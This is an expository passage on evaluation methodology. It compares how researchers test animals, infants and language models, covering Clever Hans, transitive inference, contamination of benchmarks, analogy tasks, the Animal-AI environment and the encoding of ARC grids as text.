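An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how a control can fail. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He was right in 72% of these doubtful tests and in 24% of the 25 tests in which he clearly could not see. Von Osten counted both kinds as tests without sight. By that count, Hans was right in about 34 of 64 tests, or 53%, which makes it look as though he did not need to see anyone.

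### How much a control adds

Bayes' rule shows how much a researcher should learn from a pass. Suppose she starts out thinking that a subject is equally likely to have the capacity or to rely on an alternative route. A subject with the capacity passes the test with probability 0.9, and one with only the alternative route passes with probability 0.6. If the subject passes, the probability that it has the capacity is:

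(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The pass has moved her only from 50% to 60%. She then gives a control task that blocks most uses of the alternative route. Subjects with the capacity pass it with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.1. After a second pass, the probability is:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.92

If the subject had failed the control, the probability would have dropped to 25%.

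Repeating the original test may add little evidence of the capacity. If a subject without the capacity has a 0.6 chance of having found a reliable cue, that chance applies only once, because a subject that has found the cue will keep passing. Hans correctly answered many questions in front of people who knew the answers, but his later successes added little to the evidence from the earlier ones.

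The calculation also assumes that the researcher has thought of every explanation. Suppose a second alternative route also leads to a pass on the original test with probability 0.6, but leads to a pass on the control with probability 0.8. If all three explanations start out equally likely, passing both tests raises the probability of the capacity to only 57%.

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* that people who test language models should learn from how animal researchers deal with tasks that can be passed without the capacity being tested. They describe a study by Brannon and Terrace (2000) of whether macaques can judge how many shapes are in a picture. More shapes usually cover more of the picture, so a monkey could compare areas instead. Keeping the total area constant prevents this, but then the shapes get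 smaller as their number rises, and a monkey could compare the sizes of the shapes. Brannon and Terrace used seven sets of pictures, each designed to rule out a different cue other than number.

### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants as young as six months prefer characters who help others. As Mitchell describes the experiment, the infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. When offered both shapes, almost all the infants reached for the helper. Hamlin's team considered some alternative explanations, such as a preference for upward movement, and found no clear preference in control experiments.

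Scarf and colleagues (2012) noticed that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top in the helper's scene but never bounced in the hinderer's scene. They made three versions of the show, with bouncing in the helper's scene, in the hinderer's scene or in both. Infants tended to choose the character whose scene had the bouncing, and they split evenly when both scenes had it. The version with bouncing only in the hinderer's scene is the most informative, because a liking for helpers and a liking for bouncing predict opposite choices. The even split is less informative, because it could also mean that the infants had stopped paying attention.

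Hamlin replied in 2015 with new experiments suggesting that small differences in Scarf's puppet shows might have kept infants from seeing that the climber had a goal. If so, Scarf's version had added an auxiliary demand, and infants who could tell helpers from hinderers might still have failed it.

Then 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for either character. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024) concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier studies had estimated, develops later, or does not exist. This is a problem for both sides, because they were trying to explain a preference that may hardly exist. The laboratories tested only the hill scene, so infants may still judge others' behaviour in other situations.

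### Reasoning or reward history in animals

Someone who knows that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cara can work out that Ann is taller than Cara. Researchers call this transitive inference and have studied it in many animals, including rats and wasps.

Experimenters can't tell an animal the order of the items, so they teach it with rewards. The animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, one pair at a time. The experimenter then offers B and D, which have never appeared together. *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* explains why this pair is crucial. A was always the right choice and E never was, so an animal can prefer A to E without inferring anything. B and D don't differ in this way, because each was right in one pair and wrong in another.

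But B and D may differ in value to the animal. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes value transfer theory, which holds that the wrong item in a pair picks up some of the value of the right one. Suppose A has a value of 1, and B, C and D each have a value of 0.5 from their own rewards. If a fifth of the right item's value transfers to the wrong one, B gains 0.2 from A and D gains only 0.1 from C, so B has a value of 0.7 and D has 0.6. An animal that always picks the more valuable item will choose B, just as if it had worked out the order.

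Mistakes during training can have the same effect. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* points out that an animal may rarely choose B over A because A is so clearly the better choice. It may choose D over C more often, so D ends up with more unrewarded choices than B.

Researchers can test these explanations by giving an item lower in the order many extra rewards. The mouse study cites an experiment in which animals had extra training on D and E. This should have made D more attractive than B, but the animals still chose B. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a seven-item list that began with a block of trials containing only F and G. F therefore had a long record of rewards before the subjects saw the rest of the list. The macaques learned the order anyway,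 and over many sessions they came to expect that new items would rank above F. The human participants, who were new to the task, briefly favoured F over the new items.

These results are strong evidence against explaining the choices by a simple count of rewards, though more complex reward-based models do predict much of what animals do. The explanation may also differ between species. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* reports that bees had no preference between B and D, and explains their choices by the strength of learned associations. In *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*, four hens did better than chance on new pairs, and the ratio of past rewards did not explain this for three of them. However, only two of the four reliably chose correctly between B and D.

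Allen (2006) notes that researchers refined the associative accounts to fit the five-item task. It is unclear whether those accounts would also explain how a monkey keeps track of a social hierarchy with scores of members.

Even if reward history is not the explanation, the animal may not be reasoning step by step. People, pigeons and macaques are all better at comparing items that are far apart in the order, such as B and F, than items that are close, such as B and D. If they were linking the pairs one by one, distant items should be harder to compare, because they need more links. A common explanation is that they place the items along something like a mental line, where distant items are easier to tell apart. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found something similar in small transformers, the kind of network on which most language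 models are based. The transformers were trained only on neighbouring pairs but learned to compare distant items as well, and they represented the items internally along a single line. Whether this counts as transitive inference depends on whether the test is meant to measure knowing the order or deducing it from premises.

### The animal test with a language model

Rane and colleagues gave several versions of the task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first experiment, one prompt stated how each of seven items compared with its neighbour, and the researchers then asked about every possible pair. When the items were animals in their true order of size, GPT-4o was right 97% of the time, but it could have answered many of these questions from what it had learned about animals in training. With random strings of letters, where that learning could not help, it was right 92% of the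 time. When the prompt reversed the animals' true order, so that relying on that learning would produce wrong answers, it was right 78% of the time.

The second experiment copied the procedure used with animals. In each trial, GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words and was told whether its choice was correct. It learned each neighbouring pair within three to five trials. On new pairs it scored 40%, about what guessing would give.

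Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences. That conclusion is too strong, since GPT-4o could evidently use an order in the test with random strings, where the prompt stated the comparisons. In the second experiment, it also had to work out that the words had an order at all. The Kpelle farmers had a similar problem when they failed to guess that one man owned the vine leaves. A prompt that mentioned a hidden ranking without revealing it would help to show whether GPT-4o was unable to make the inferences or did not detect that there was an order.

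Earlier training may affect whether a model infers an order among the items. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers* (2025), small transformers had to learn the pairs from examples in their input. They succeeded at transitive inference after earlier training on fitting straight lines to data, a different task that also has an ordered structure.

### Test items in the training data

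Animals, like computers, can also pass a task by memorising the answers. Rane and colleagues describe a 1967 study in which chimpanzees were over 90% accurate at picking the picture that matched a sample. Control trials showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to pick in which situation, instead of the single rule "pick the same one". Pigeons in a 2008 study memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when there were many more, up to 768.

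Language models learn from a large part of the internet, which includes many published tests and their answers. Mitchell distinguishes three ways this can raise a score. In data contamination, the training data contain the test question itself. In approximate retrieval, a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, the model pieces together an answer from similar questions. A model can also use a shortcut, an unintended clue in the test, as when some models solve grid puzzles with rules the designers never intended. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that even simple features can predict the answers to benchmark questions.

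A model may pass a test because it has already read the questions or similar ones. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing questions about things that don't exist. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) bases a test on transitive inference but uses invented names, in case the model has read the classic examples. Researchers can also rewrite an existing question and see whether the model can still answer it. In an example from *ThinkBench* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 correctly answered a question about a philosopher's view of animals, but answered wrongly after it was altered. The altered version may have been harder, and researchers need to give both versions to people to rule that out.

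Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 and people 18 problems that asked which of two stories was analogous to an original story. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. The correct story also often resembled the original story sentence by sentence. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's overall score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. People may therefore have relied on the resemblance too, and 18 problems are too few to show that GPT-4 relied on it more.

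### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

The longest dispute of this kind is about letter analogies. For example, if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*. In Webb and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 university students on most types of problem.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response: Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, suspected that GPT-3 was partly reproducing its training data and wrote new problems with a scrambled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell tested this more systematically, using alphabets with up to 20 letters moved and alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45%. The models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar, while people did about equally well with every alphabet. Both people and models did badly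 on the most complex problems.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, tested their explanation that counting was the obstacle. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code. Because Hodel and West's problems were already online, Webb and colleagues also checked for contamination from training data. GPT-4 did equally well with code on a new alphabet. Without code, a version whose training data ended before the problems appeared did as badly as the newer version.

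The evidence that the problems require counting is weaker than the evidence against contamination. Lewis and Mitchell had asked GPT-4 which letter came next in the scrambled alphabets, and it was right every time. Finding the next letter does not require knowing its numerical position. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 use code, they also let it write out its reasoning before answering, whereas without code they told it to give only the answer. The reasoning alone might have produced much of the improvement.

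More recent models do much better. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a study by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on one set of symbolic analogies, but GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not. In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi tested five newer models on 1,200 of the scrambled-alphabet problems from Webb's benchmark (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*). Half the problems used neighbouring letters, and half used letters two places apart.

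| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb's study had scored 51.5% on the problems with letters two places apart. So a scrambled alphabet is no longer a serious obstacle for the best models, though Lewis and Mitchell were right about the ones they tested.

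GPT-5.4's score is less clear evidence about its capacity for analogy. Long and colleagues used a single alphabet from a published benchmark, so problems designed to be absent from the training data may since have become part of it. Such exposure can't fully explain the score, because the weaker models could have seen the same material. A fresh alphabet, like the one Webb and colleagues used as a check, would be an easy way to test whether exposure contributed.

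The low scores are also hard to interpret, because Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer, and some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable analogies. When the models had to replace a letter that was out of sequence, with letters two places apart, Qwen got 3% of the problems right and GLM got 7%. In Webb's study, GPT-4 with code made ten errors on the same kind of problem, and all ten followed a different rule that also fitted the example. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that alternative rules also accounted for about 39% of human errors.

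### Morgan's Canon

In the 1890s the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. This rule, now known as Morgan's Canon, favours the explanation that Hans noticed head movements over the explanation that he did arithmetic. Rane and colleagues recommend it to guard against reading human abilities into animals and models.

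The main objection to the Canon is that it biases researchers towards "simple" explanations. If they accept a lower explanation whenever it fits the results, a critic can keep denying a real capacity by thinking of new lower explanations. The Canon is easier to defend as advice about how probable to consider the capacity before testing. Suppose a cautious researcher in the earlier example had started at 20% instead of 50%. After the same two passes she would have reached 75% instead of 92%, so well-controlled tests could still persuade her.

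"Simple" can also mean different things. A chimpanzee that learns 17 separate rules needs no general idea of sameness, so under the Canon we should prefer that explanation, although "it picks the matching picture" is much shorter. Researchers have had to complicate reward-based models of transitive inference to explain new results, and at some point it may be simpler to say that the animal knows the order.

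A lower explanation also has to predict when the subject will fail. Pfungst's explanation implied that Hans would fail when the questioner did not know the answer, and he did. The common objection that a language model only predicts the next word does not identify an alternative route to its success, because it doesn't indicate which questions the model should get wrong. Critics who say that apes pass belief tests by reading behaviour also have to predict when the apes will fail.

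Mitchell thinks that AI research has the opposite bias. Researchers who offer "killjoy" explanations get called AI deniers, she writes, and hear that their negative results are not worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. She proposes six principles:

1. Be aware of the tendency to see human qualities in other minds.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and run controls for alternative strategies.
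3. Vary the test items.
4. Be curious about the mechanisms behind a score.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study failures and welcome negative results.

Most of these would help to detect subjects that, like Clever Hans, pass a test without the capacity it is meant to measure. The distinction between performance and competence mainly helps researchers avoid underrating subjects that fail for irrelevant reasons.

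When the evidence does not show whether a subject has a capacity, Rane and colleagues suggest adding the word "functional" to the capacity's name. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to pups that are too young to hunt, and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults think about what the pups know. The term is useful as long as researchers also say when the behaviour occurs. For example, a report that Hans had functional arithmetic would need to add that he answered correctly only when he could see someone who knew the answer.

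## Whether to give every subject the same task or an equivalent one

A researcher who compares two kinds of subject has to consider whether either could fail the test despite having the capacity, or pass without using it. She can give every subject the same procedure or adapt the procedure to each. An identical procedure is easy to describe and repeat, but it may demand more of one subject than of the other. Adapting the procedure can reduce that inequality, but the researcher chooses each adjustment, and one that makes the task easier for one kind of subject can create or erase a difference between them.

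The choice of task can reverse the usual ranking of species. *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans* reports an experiment in which animals chose between two plates of food. The temporary plate was removed if an animal ate from the permanent one first, so animals got more food by starting with the temporary plate. Cleaner wrasses face a similar choice on the reef, where visiting fish leave if a cleaner ignores them, while resident fish wait. Once the animals had learned this, the experimenters swapped the roles of the plates. All six adult fish learned the new arrangement within ten sessions, as did seven of eight capuchins, but only one of three orang-utans and neither of two chimpanzees did. Parrish and Beran (2012), in *Thinking Animals*, warn that presenting several species with the same task does not amount to "giving the same test".

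### Varying the conditions within each species

Nobody knows how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or how many worms are worth as much to a goldfish as a food pellet is to a rat. *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) therefore recommends varying conditions such as hunger and reward size within each species instead of trying to equate them between species. Psychologists call this control by systematic variation.

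Bitterman's example concerns how long animals keep responding after rewards stop. Rats rewarded on a random half of their training trials usually persist longer than rats rewarded on every trial. African mouthbreeders, a type of fish, did the opposite. A difference in hunger between the rats and the fish is unlikely to explain this, because the experimenters kept some fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier, and found the same pattern at both levels.

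This comparison needs much less than full equivalence. It does not matter whether fish respond more slowly than rats, because the researcher compares the direction of an effect within each species. The conclusion still depends on the range of hunger levels she tested. If the rats' hunger corresponds to a level that no fish reached, hunger could still explain the difference between the species.

The method also requires many animals, since five conditions with three levels each give 243 combinations to test. Bitterman accepts that researchers will have to test only a sample of these, and suggests ways to judge whether the sample is enough. The absence of an effect in one species is more convincing if the effect fails to appear under many conditions in that species and appears under many in another. For example, extra training on a choice sometimes makes it easier for rats to reverse that choice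 later. Since even rats fail to show this effect more often than not, its absence in two fish experiments is weak evidence that fish lack it. Evolutionary relationships can also reduce the testing needed. If rats and monkeys show an effect and neither goldfish nor pigeons do, it takes less work to show that turtles also lack it.

### Macphail's challenge

Some of the differences that Bitterman reports look like differences in kind but may come from the test conditions. Rats switched from a preferred food to a less preferred one perform worse than rats that have had the less preferred food all along, as if they were disappointed. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to four kept responding just as quickly as before. But rats also fail to show the effect when they are not very hungry, for instance, or when a long interval separates the two rewards. The goldfish may have been in a similar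 situation.

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail made a general argument of this kind. He proposed, as a null hypothesis, that non-human vertebrates do not differ from one another in intelligence, either in kind or in amount. He argued that apparent differences could come from "contextual variables" such as eyesight, dexterity and motivation, which are much like auxiliary demands. Other researchers were mostly hostile to the hypothesis. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, quote two commentators who called it "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition".

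Several species differences have since shrunk, as Macphail would have predicted. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) describes experiments in which animals learned to choose between two objects, then between two new ones, and so on. Monkeys learned to use the first trial with a new pair to choose correctly on the second, where their accuracy rose from about 65% to about 98%. Rats reached only about 75% on trials two to ten, even after 78 pairs. When other researchers used smells instead of objects, rats improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys.

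Pigeons needed a less obvious change to the task of choosing which of two pictures matches a sample. Monkeys could immediately apply the matching rule to new pictures, but pigeons long seemed unable to. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, explain that pigeons tend to memorise the whole display. There are only four displays to learn with two training pictures, and 12 with three. When pigeons trained with three pictures and had to peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, they did as well as monkeys when the new pictures were a colour and a shape. Both species did badly when the new pictures were two shapes. This shared failure is useful evidence because merely making the test easier would not obviously have produced it.

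Accuracy on a list-learning task changed in a similar way. Monkeys and pigeons can both learn to touch five pictures in a fixed order. When experimenters then showed only two of the pictures at a time, pigeons were at chance on pairs from the middle of the list. In a later experiment with a four-picture list, the experimenters mixed a few trials with the middle pair into the familiar task, and all four pigeons did well. This change in procedure does not explain a difference in response times that the original studies also found. Monkeys took longer to start when the first picture of a pair came later in the list, as if they were running through it from the beginning, and pigeons did not.

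The main difficulty with Macphail's position, as with any appeal to auxiliary demands, is that no experiment can exclude every contextual variable, as he acknowledged. The survival of his hypothesis is therefore weak evidence of equal intelligence. Colombo and Scarf reply that some contextual variables are much more plausible than others. An apparatus that keeps an animal from seeing the stimulus properly is a serious explanation for failure, but a small difference in picture size usually isn't.

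Differences between species are harder to attribute to motivation or eyesight when each species' performance is compared across two kinds of task. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites evidence that primates learn visual categories faster when a single feature defines them, so that attending to that feature alone helps, and that pigeons do not. Low motivation or poor eyesight should slow pigeons down on both kinds of category, and would not by itself remove the advantage of single-feature categories. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from studies of birds that intelligence does vary between species and that some intelligent behaviour goes beyond learned associations.

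Colombo and Scarf accept half of Macphail's hypothesis. They see no differences in kind between species, but they think species differ in how carefully a researcher has to arrange the conditions. A monkey can transfer the matching rule after touching the sample once and training with two pictures, and a pigeon can't, so the monkey is more flexible. This is reasonable, but it takes the primate conditions as the standard. People designed these tasks, and people see and handle things much as monkeys do. Pigeons may need so many adjustments partly because the original conditions suited them so poorly.

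### The transfer index

The psychologist Duane Rumbaugh tried to put different primates on an equal footing by matching what they had learned. An animal chooses between two stimuli, one of which brings food. Training continues until it reaches a set rate of correct choices, either 67% or 84%, however many trials that takes. The experimenter then switches the reward to the other stimulus and records how well the animal adapts:

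transfer index = percentage correct after the switch / percentage correct before it

The first trial after the switch does not count, because the animal has no way of knowing that anything has changed.

In *Age effects on transfer index performance and executive control in baboons*, Bonté, Kemp and Fagot (2014) gave 19 baboons a touchscreen version of the test. One baboon needed about 8 trials per pair to reach 67% correct, and another needed 26. After the switch, the group averaged 70.2% correct with the 67% target and 67.3% with the 84% target. Dividing each average by its target gives indices of 1.05 and 0.80.

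Rumbaugh used two targets to separate two ways of learning. An animal that has only attached value to one stimulus should find the switch harder after more training, because it has more to unlearn. An animal that has learned a rule, such as "if your choice stops being rewarded, take the other one", should do no worse after more training and may do better. Bonté and colleagues interpret the baboons' drop of 0.25 as a sign of the first kind of learning, and contrast it with positive values reported for apes.

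However, most of that drop comes from dividing by a larger number. If the baboons had scored 70.2% after both targets, their index would still have fallen from 1.05 to 0.84. An animal that made no mistakes after either switch would show a bigger drop than the baboons did, from 1.49 to 1.19. The percentages after the switch are easier to interpret. They fell by less than three points, a small but statistically significant change.

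The index also equates the animals only in accuracy. At the lower target, individual indices ranged from 0.61 for a female of nearly 14 to 1.29 for a male of three, and younger baboons generally did better. A comparison of species based on a few animals could easily reflect their ages. Matching also discards many of the pairs that the animals learned fastest, because the program dropped any pair on which a baboon overshot the target. At the lower target, it dropped an average of 140 pairs per baboon, and the analysis used 40.

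### The Animal-AI Environment

A virtual laboratory lets researchers give people and programs exactly the same scene. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-dimensional video game modelled on the rooms in which psychologists test animals. The subject controls a ball-shaped agent in a fenced square arena and has to collect food, shown as green or gold spheres, before time runs out. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels, transparent barriers and boxes that the agent can push. Touching a red zone ends the trial with a penalty, so researchers can use these zones to copy the raised mazes that keep rats on the path. The program turns off the lights where an experimenter would lower a screen in front of an animal.

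Some tasks change less than others when adapted this way. A radial maze, in which a rat has to collect food from eight arms without revisiting any, needs only walls and spheres. But the agent cannot grasp anything, so in the string-pulling task it instead hooks the food with a U-shaped block and drags it out of a red zone. Both versions involve moving food with a tool, but the movements are quite different.

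Beyret and colleagues also had to let untrained programs learn skills that a rat already has when it arrives at the laboratory, such as walking round an obstacle and pushing things. They therefore provided a practice arena and kept the actual tests secret until the end of a competition in 2019. Most entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

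The test set has 300 tasks with three variants each, making 900 layouts, in ten levels from simple food retrieval to causal reasoning. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, compare several programs with 59 children aged 6 to 10, who each played four tasks per level. The children did significantly better overall than the best competition entries, but the two leading entries beat them at food retrieval and roughly matched them on choices between rewards. The children and the programs all had trouble with causal reasoning, comparing quantities, and the level on object permanence and working memory.

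Two newly trained programs did worse than the competition's winners, even though they had already practised on 300 of the 900 test layouts and the winners had seen none. Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th out of 64, and PPO would have placed 61st, one place below a program that acted at random. A program with fixed, hand-written rules, such as steering towards any food it detects, was surprisingly competitive on the level called Internal Modelling, where the lights go out and the subject is supposed to keep track of its surroundings, so some of those tasks can evidently be solved another way.

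The environment's largest set of tests for a single ability has more than 12,000 tasks on object permanence. In a typical task, the agent is frozen while food drops behind a wall, and must then go to the right hiding place. A large set allows many controls, such as versions that require the same journey but keep the food in view. In a 2024 study of three such tasks with controls, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues found that children did well throughout, while neither Dreamer-v3 nor PPO showed the pattern that a robust grasp of hidden objects would produce.

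In the same year, Mecattaf and colleagues let multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, steer the agent by writing commands. The models completed some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. Those models were much weaker than current ones, so the result is a poor guide to how well today's would do.

### One scene, several tests

The layout of the arena may be identical for every subject, but what reaches the subject is not.

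| | Child | Trained program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A moving picture on a screen | Small images, or readings of distance and object type | Separate images or a description in text |
| Response | Keys or a controller | One of nine moves at each time step | Written commands |
| Earlier experience | Years of handling real objects | Millions of steps in practice arenas | Text and images from training |

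In the current version, a human player sees 1200 × 800 pixels, about 234 times as many as the 64 × 64 that Dreamer-v3 and PPO received. A distant piece of food that a child sees clearly may be a speck in the programs' image or missing from it.

A different input can also remove information that the task requires. Voudouris and colleagues adapted the box in which rats press a lever for food, replacing the lever with a button. Only colour shows which side of the button works. Their rule-based program measured the distance and type of objects along 45 lines of sight but did not receive colours, so it could find the button but could not detect which side to press.

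For a language model, a text description can give away the answer. The sentence "the food rolled behind the blue wall" turns an object-permanence task into reading comprehension, because whoever wrote it has already tracked the food. Images avoid this, but if the model gets one before the food moves and one afterwards, it never sees where the food went. The earlier images may also stay in its input, like the letters in the n-back task. If the game waits for the model's next command, the model can think for as long as its developers allow, while a child has to act before time runs out.

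Researchers would do better to give each subject a control task in its own format, with the same route but the food in view, and measure how much worse it does when the food is hidden. This is Bitterman's approach again, comparing conditions within each kind of subject. Giving the child a blurry image and the model a controller would add demands to both without showing which ones matter. Developers who adapt a test setup for a grid game face the same problem.

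### Measurement layouts

A control task isolates one demand at a time. In 2023, Burden and colleagues, including several researchers behind Animal-AI, proposed a way to estimate multiple capacities at once from a large set of tasks, using models they call measurement layouts.

The researcher first codes what each task requires, such as how far away the food is, how complicated the route is and how long the food stays hidden. She then records which tasks a subject passes. The model compares the subject's level in each capacity with the corresponding demand. A simple version, with two capacities, looks like this:

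chance of passing = g(route skill − route demand) × g(memory − memory demand)

The function g turns the difference between skill and demand into a probability. It is 0.5 when the two are equal, about 0.88 when skill is 2 units higher and about 0.12 when it is 2 units lower. Multiplying the probabilities means that a good memory can't make up for getting lost. Here are two invented subjects on three tasks with the same route.

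| Task | Route demand | Memory demand | Subject with route skill 3, memory 1 | Subject with route skill 1, memory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food in view | 1 | None | 88% | 50% |
| Food hidden briefly | 1 | 1 | 44% | 44% |
| Food hidden for longer | 1 | 3 | 10% | 25% |

The second task alone makes the subjects look the same, but the other two show that they fail for different reasons. In practice the researcher doesn't know the subjects' skills and infers them from the passes and failures. Bayesian statistics gives her a range of plausible values for each capacity, which is wide if few tasks test that capacity. She can then use these estimates and the demands of a new task to predict how a subject will do on it.

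Unlike factor analysis, this method does not require a large population of comparable subjects, which is a great advantage with AI models. One subject can be enough because the variation comes from the tasks. Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 entries in the Animal-AI competition and to 30 synthetic agents on the object-permanence battery. Synthetic agents are useful for checking the method because researchers can build in a weakness and see whether the results show it.

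The results can be no better than the researcher's coding of each task's demands. Suppose that the longer the food stays hidden, the further away it is. A subject that fails these tasks may have a poor memory or trouble with long journeys, and the model cannot distinguish between the two. If the researcher coded only the hiding time, the failures will count as evidence of poor memory. More tasks of the same kind will make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate, so the researcher has to design tasks in which the demands vary separately.

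Comparing different kinds of subject creates a further problem because a capacity estimate uses the units of the demand. A memory level of 3, for example, means that the subject can cope with a certain hiding time. But ten seconds of hiding may demand a lot from a child and nothing from a model that still has the earlier images in its input. Tasks with the same label can therefore make different demands, which is another form of differential item functioning. The researcher has to check whether one set of codes predicts both subjects' failures equally well.

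### Capacities tied to a body

All these methods assume that a capacity can be separated from the senses and movements through which a subject shows it. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject this assumption. In their view, how an animal senses and moves is part of its cognition, so subtracting it as a confounding factor removes some of what the researcher wanted to study. They consider Macphail's programme misguided for this reason.

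Their argument is partly about how nervous systems are organized. Some visual areas of the primate brain also take part in attention, working memory and judging number, and it is hard to say which of these functions are visual and which are cognitive. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm goes on exploring. A test that treats the arms only as tools of a central mind may miss much of how an octopus solves problems.

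Barton and Barrett also describe experiments on infants. In the A-not-B task, an experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in one place, A, and then hides it in another, B, while the infant watches. Many infants still reach for A. But an infant who fails can pass if the experimenter attaches weights to its arms during part of the test, or has it stand instead of sit. Barton and Barrett argue that these changes should not matter if the test reveals a stable idea of the object in the infant's head. They would attribute object permanence to the whole infant, including its body.

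The experiments show that the score depends on the body, but they also fit a more ordinary explanation. An infant could know where the toy is and still repeat a practised reach, and weights that change how its arms feel could break the habit. In that case, the habit is an auxiliary demand that the weights remove. A version without reaching, such as one that records where the infant looks, might distinguish the two explanations.

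Another of their examples is a study in which Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues performed sleight of hand for three species of monkey. The monkeys' expectations depended on whether their own thumbs were opposable, which suggests that watching a hand draws on experience of having a similar one. The species also differ in many other ways, so the thumb may not be the whole explanation.

Both sides of the dispute can explain why rats learn quickly with smells and slowly with objects. Macphail's supporters can say that the rats had the capacity all along but the test with objects failed to show it, while Barton and Barrett can say that rats have a skill with smells and no species-neutral amount of learning ability underlying it. A transfer test would help to decide between these explanations. If rats that had mastered the rule with smells immediately applied it to objects they could easily tell apart,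 the rule would not be tied to one sense.

Colombo and Scarf report that honeybees trained to match a sample applied the rule to new stimuli perceived through a different sense, which no experiment has shown in non-human primates. So matching, at least in bees, does not seem to depend on the sense through which they learned it. The result doesn't show whether the same is true of judging a hand movement or exploring with an arm, where changing the body or the sense may change the capacity being measured.

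## What changes when a visual puzzle is turned into text

Many reasoning tests consist of pictures, which researchers usually turn into text before giving them to a language model. The best-studied case is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted people and machines to compete fairly, so he designed the puzzles to depend only on knowledge that may be innate in people, such as that the world contains objects and that they can be counted. However, language models usually receive the grids as numbers instead of the coloured squares that people see.

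### One grid in two forms

Imagine a small grid with a red bar at the top, a green square in the middle and a blue square at the bottom, all on a black background. ARC's standard code writes black as 0, blue as 1, red as 2 and green as 3, so a model receives this:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 2 2 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 3 3 0 0
0 0 3 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 0 0 0
0 1 1 0 0 0
```

Converting a grid puzzle into text removes some of the work of solving it. A model that receives an image has to find the edges of the cells, but in the text each cell is already a separate symbol with an exact position. The symbol also identifies the cell's colour exactly. A badly rendered green may look like cyan in an image, but the digits that stand for them, 3 and 8, are easy to tell apart. The solver can find the size of the grid by counting symbols, and can write its answer in the same symbols.

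Writing the colours as numbers also gives them an order and arithmetic properties that they lack in the picture. If green is 3 and red is 2, a solver can rank the colours, add them or separate the odd ones from the even ones, and any of these operations might happen to fit the examples.

The text no longer shows shapes at a glance. In the picture, the upper and lower halves of the green square touch. A language model reads the grid as one long sequence, with five other numbers between a green cell and the one directly below it. In a grid 30 cells wide, the largest in ARC, 29 numbers separate the two cells. The model can still recover the square by keeping track of rows and columns, much as a person could reconstruct a drawing from a list of coordinates.

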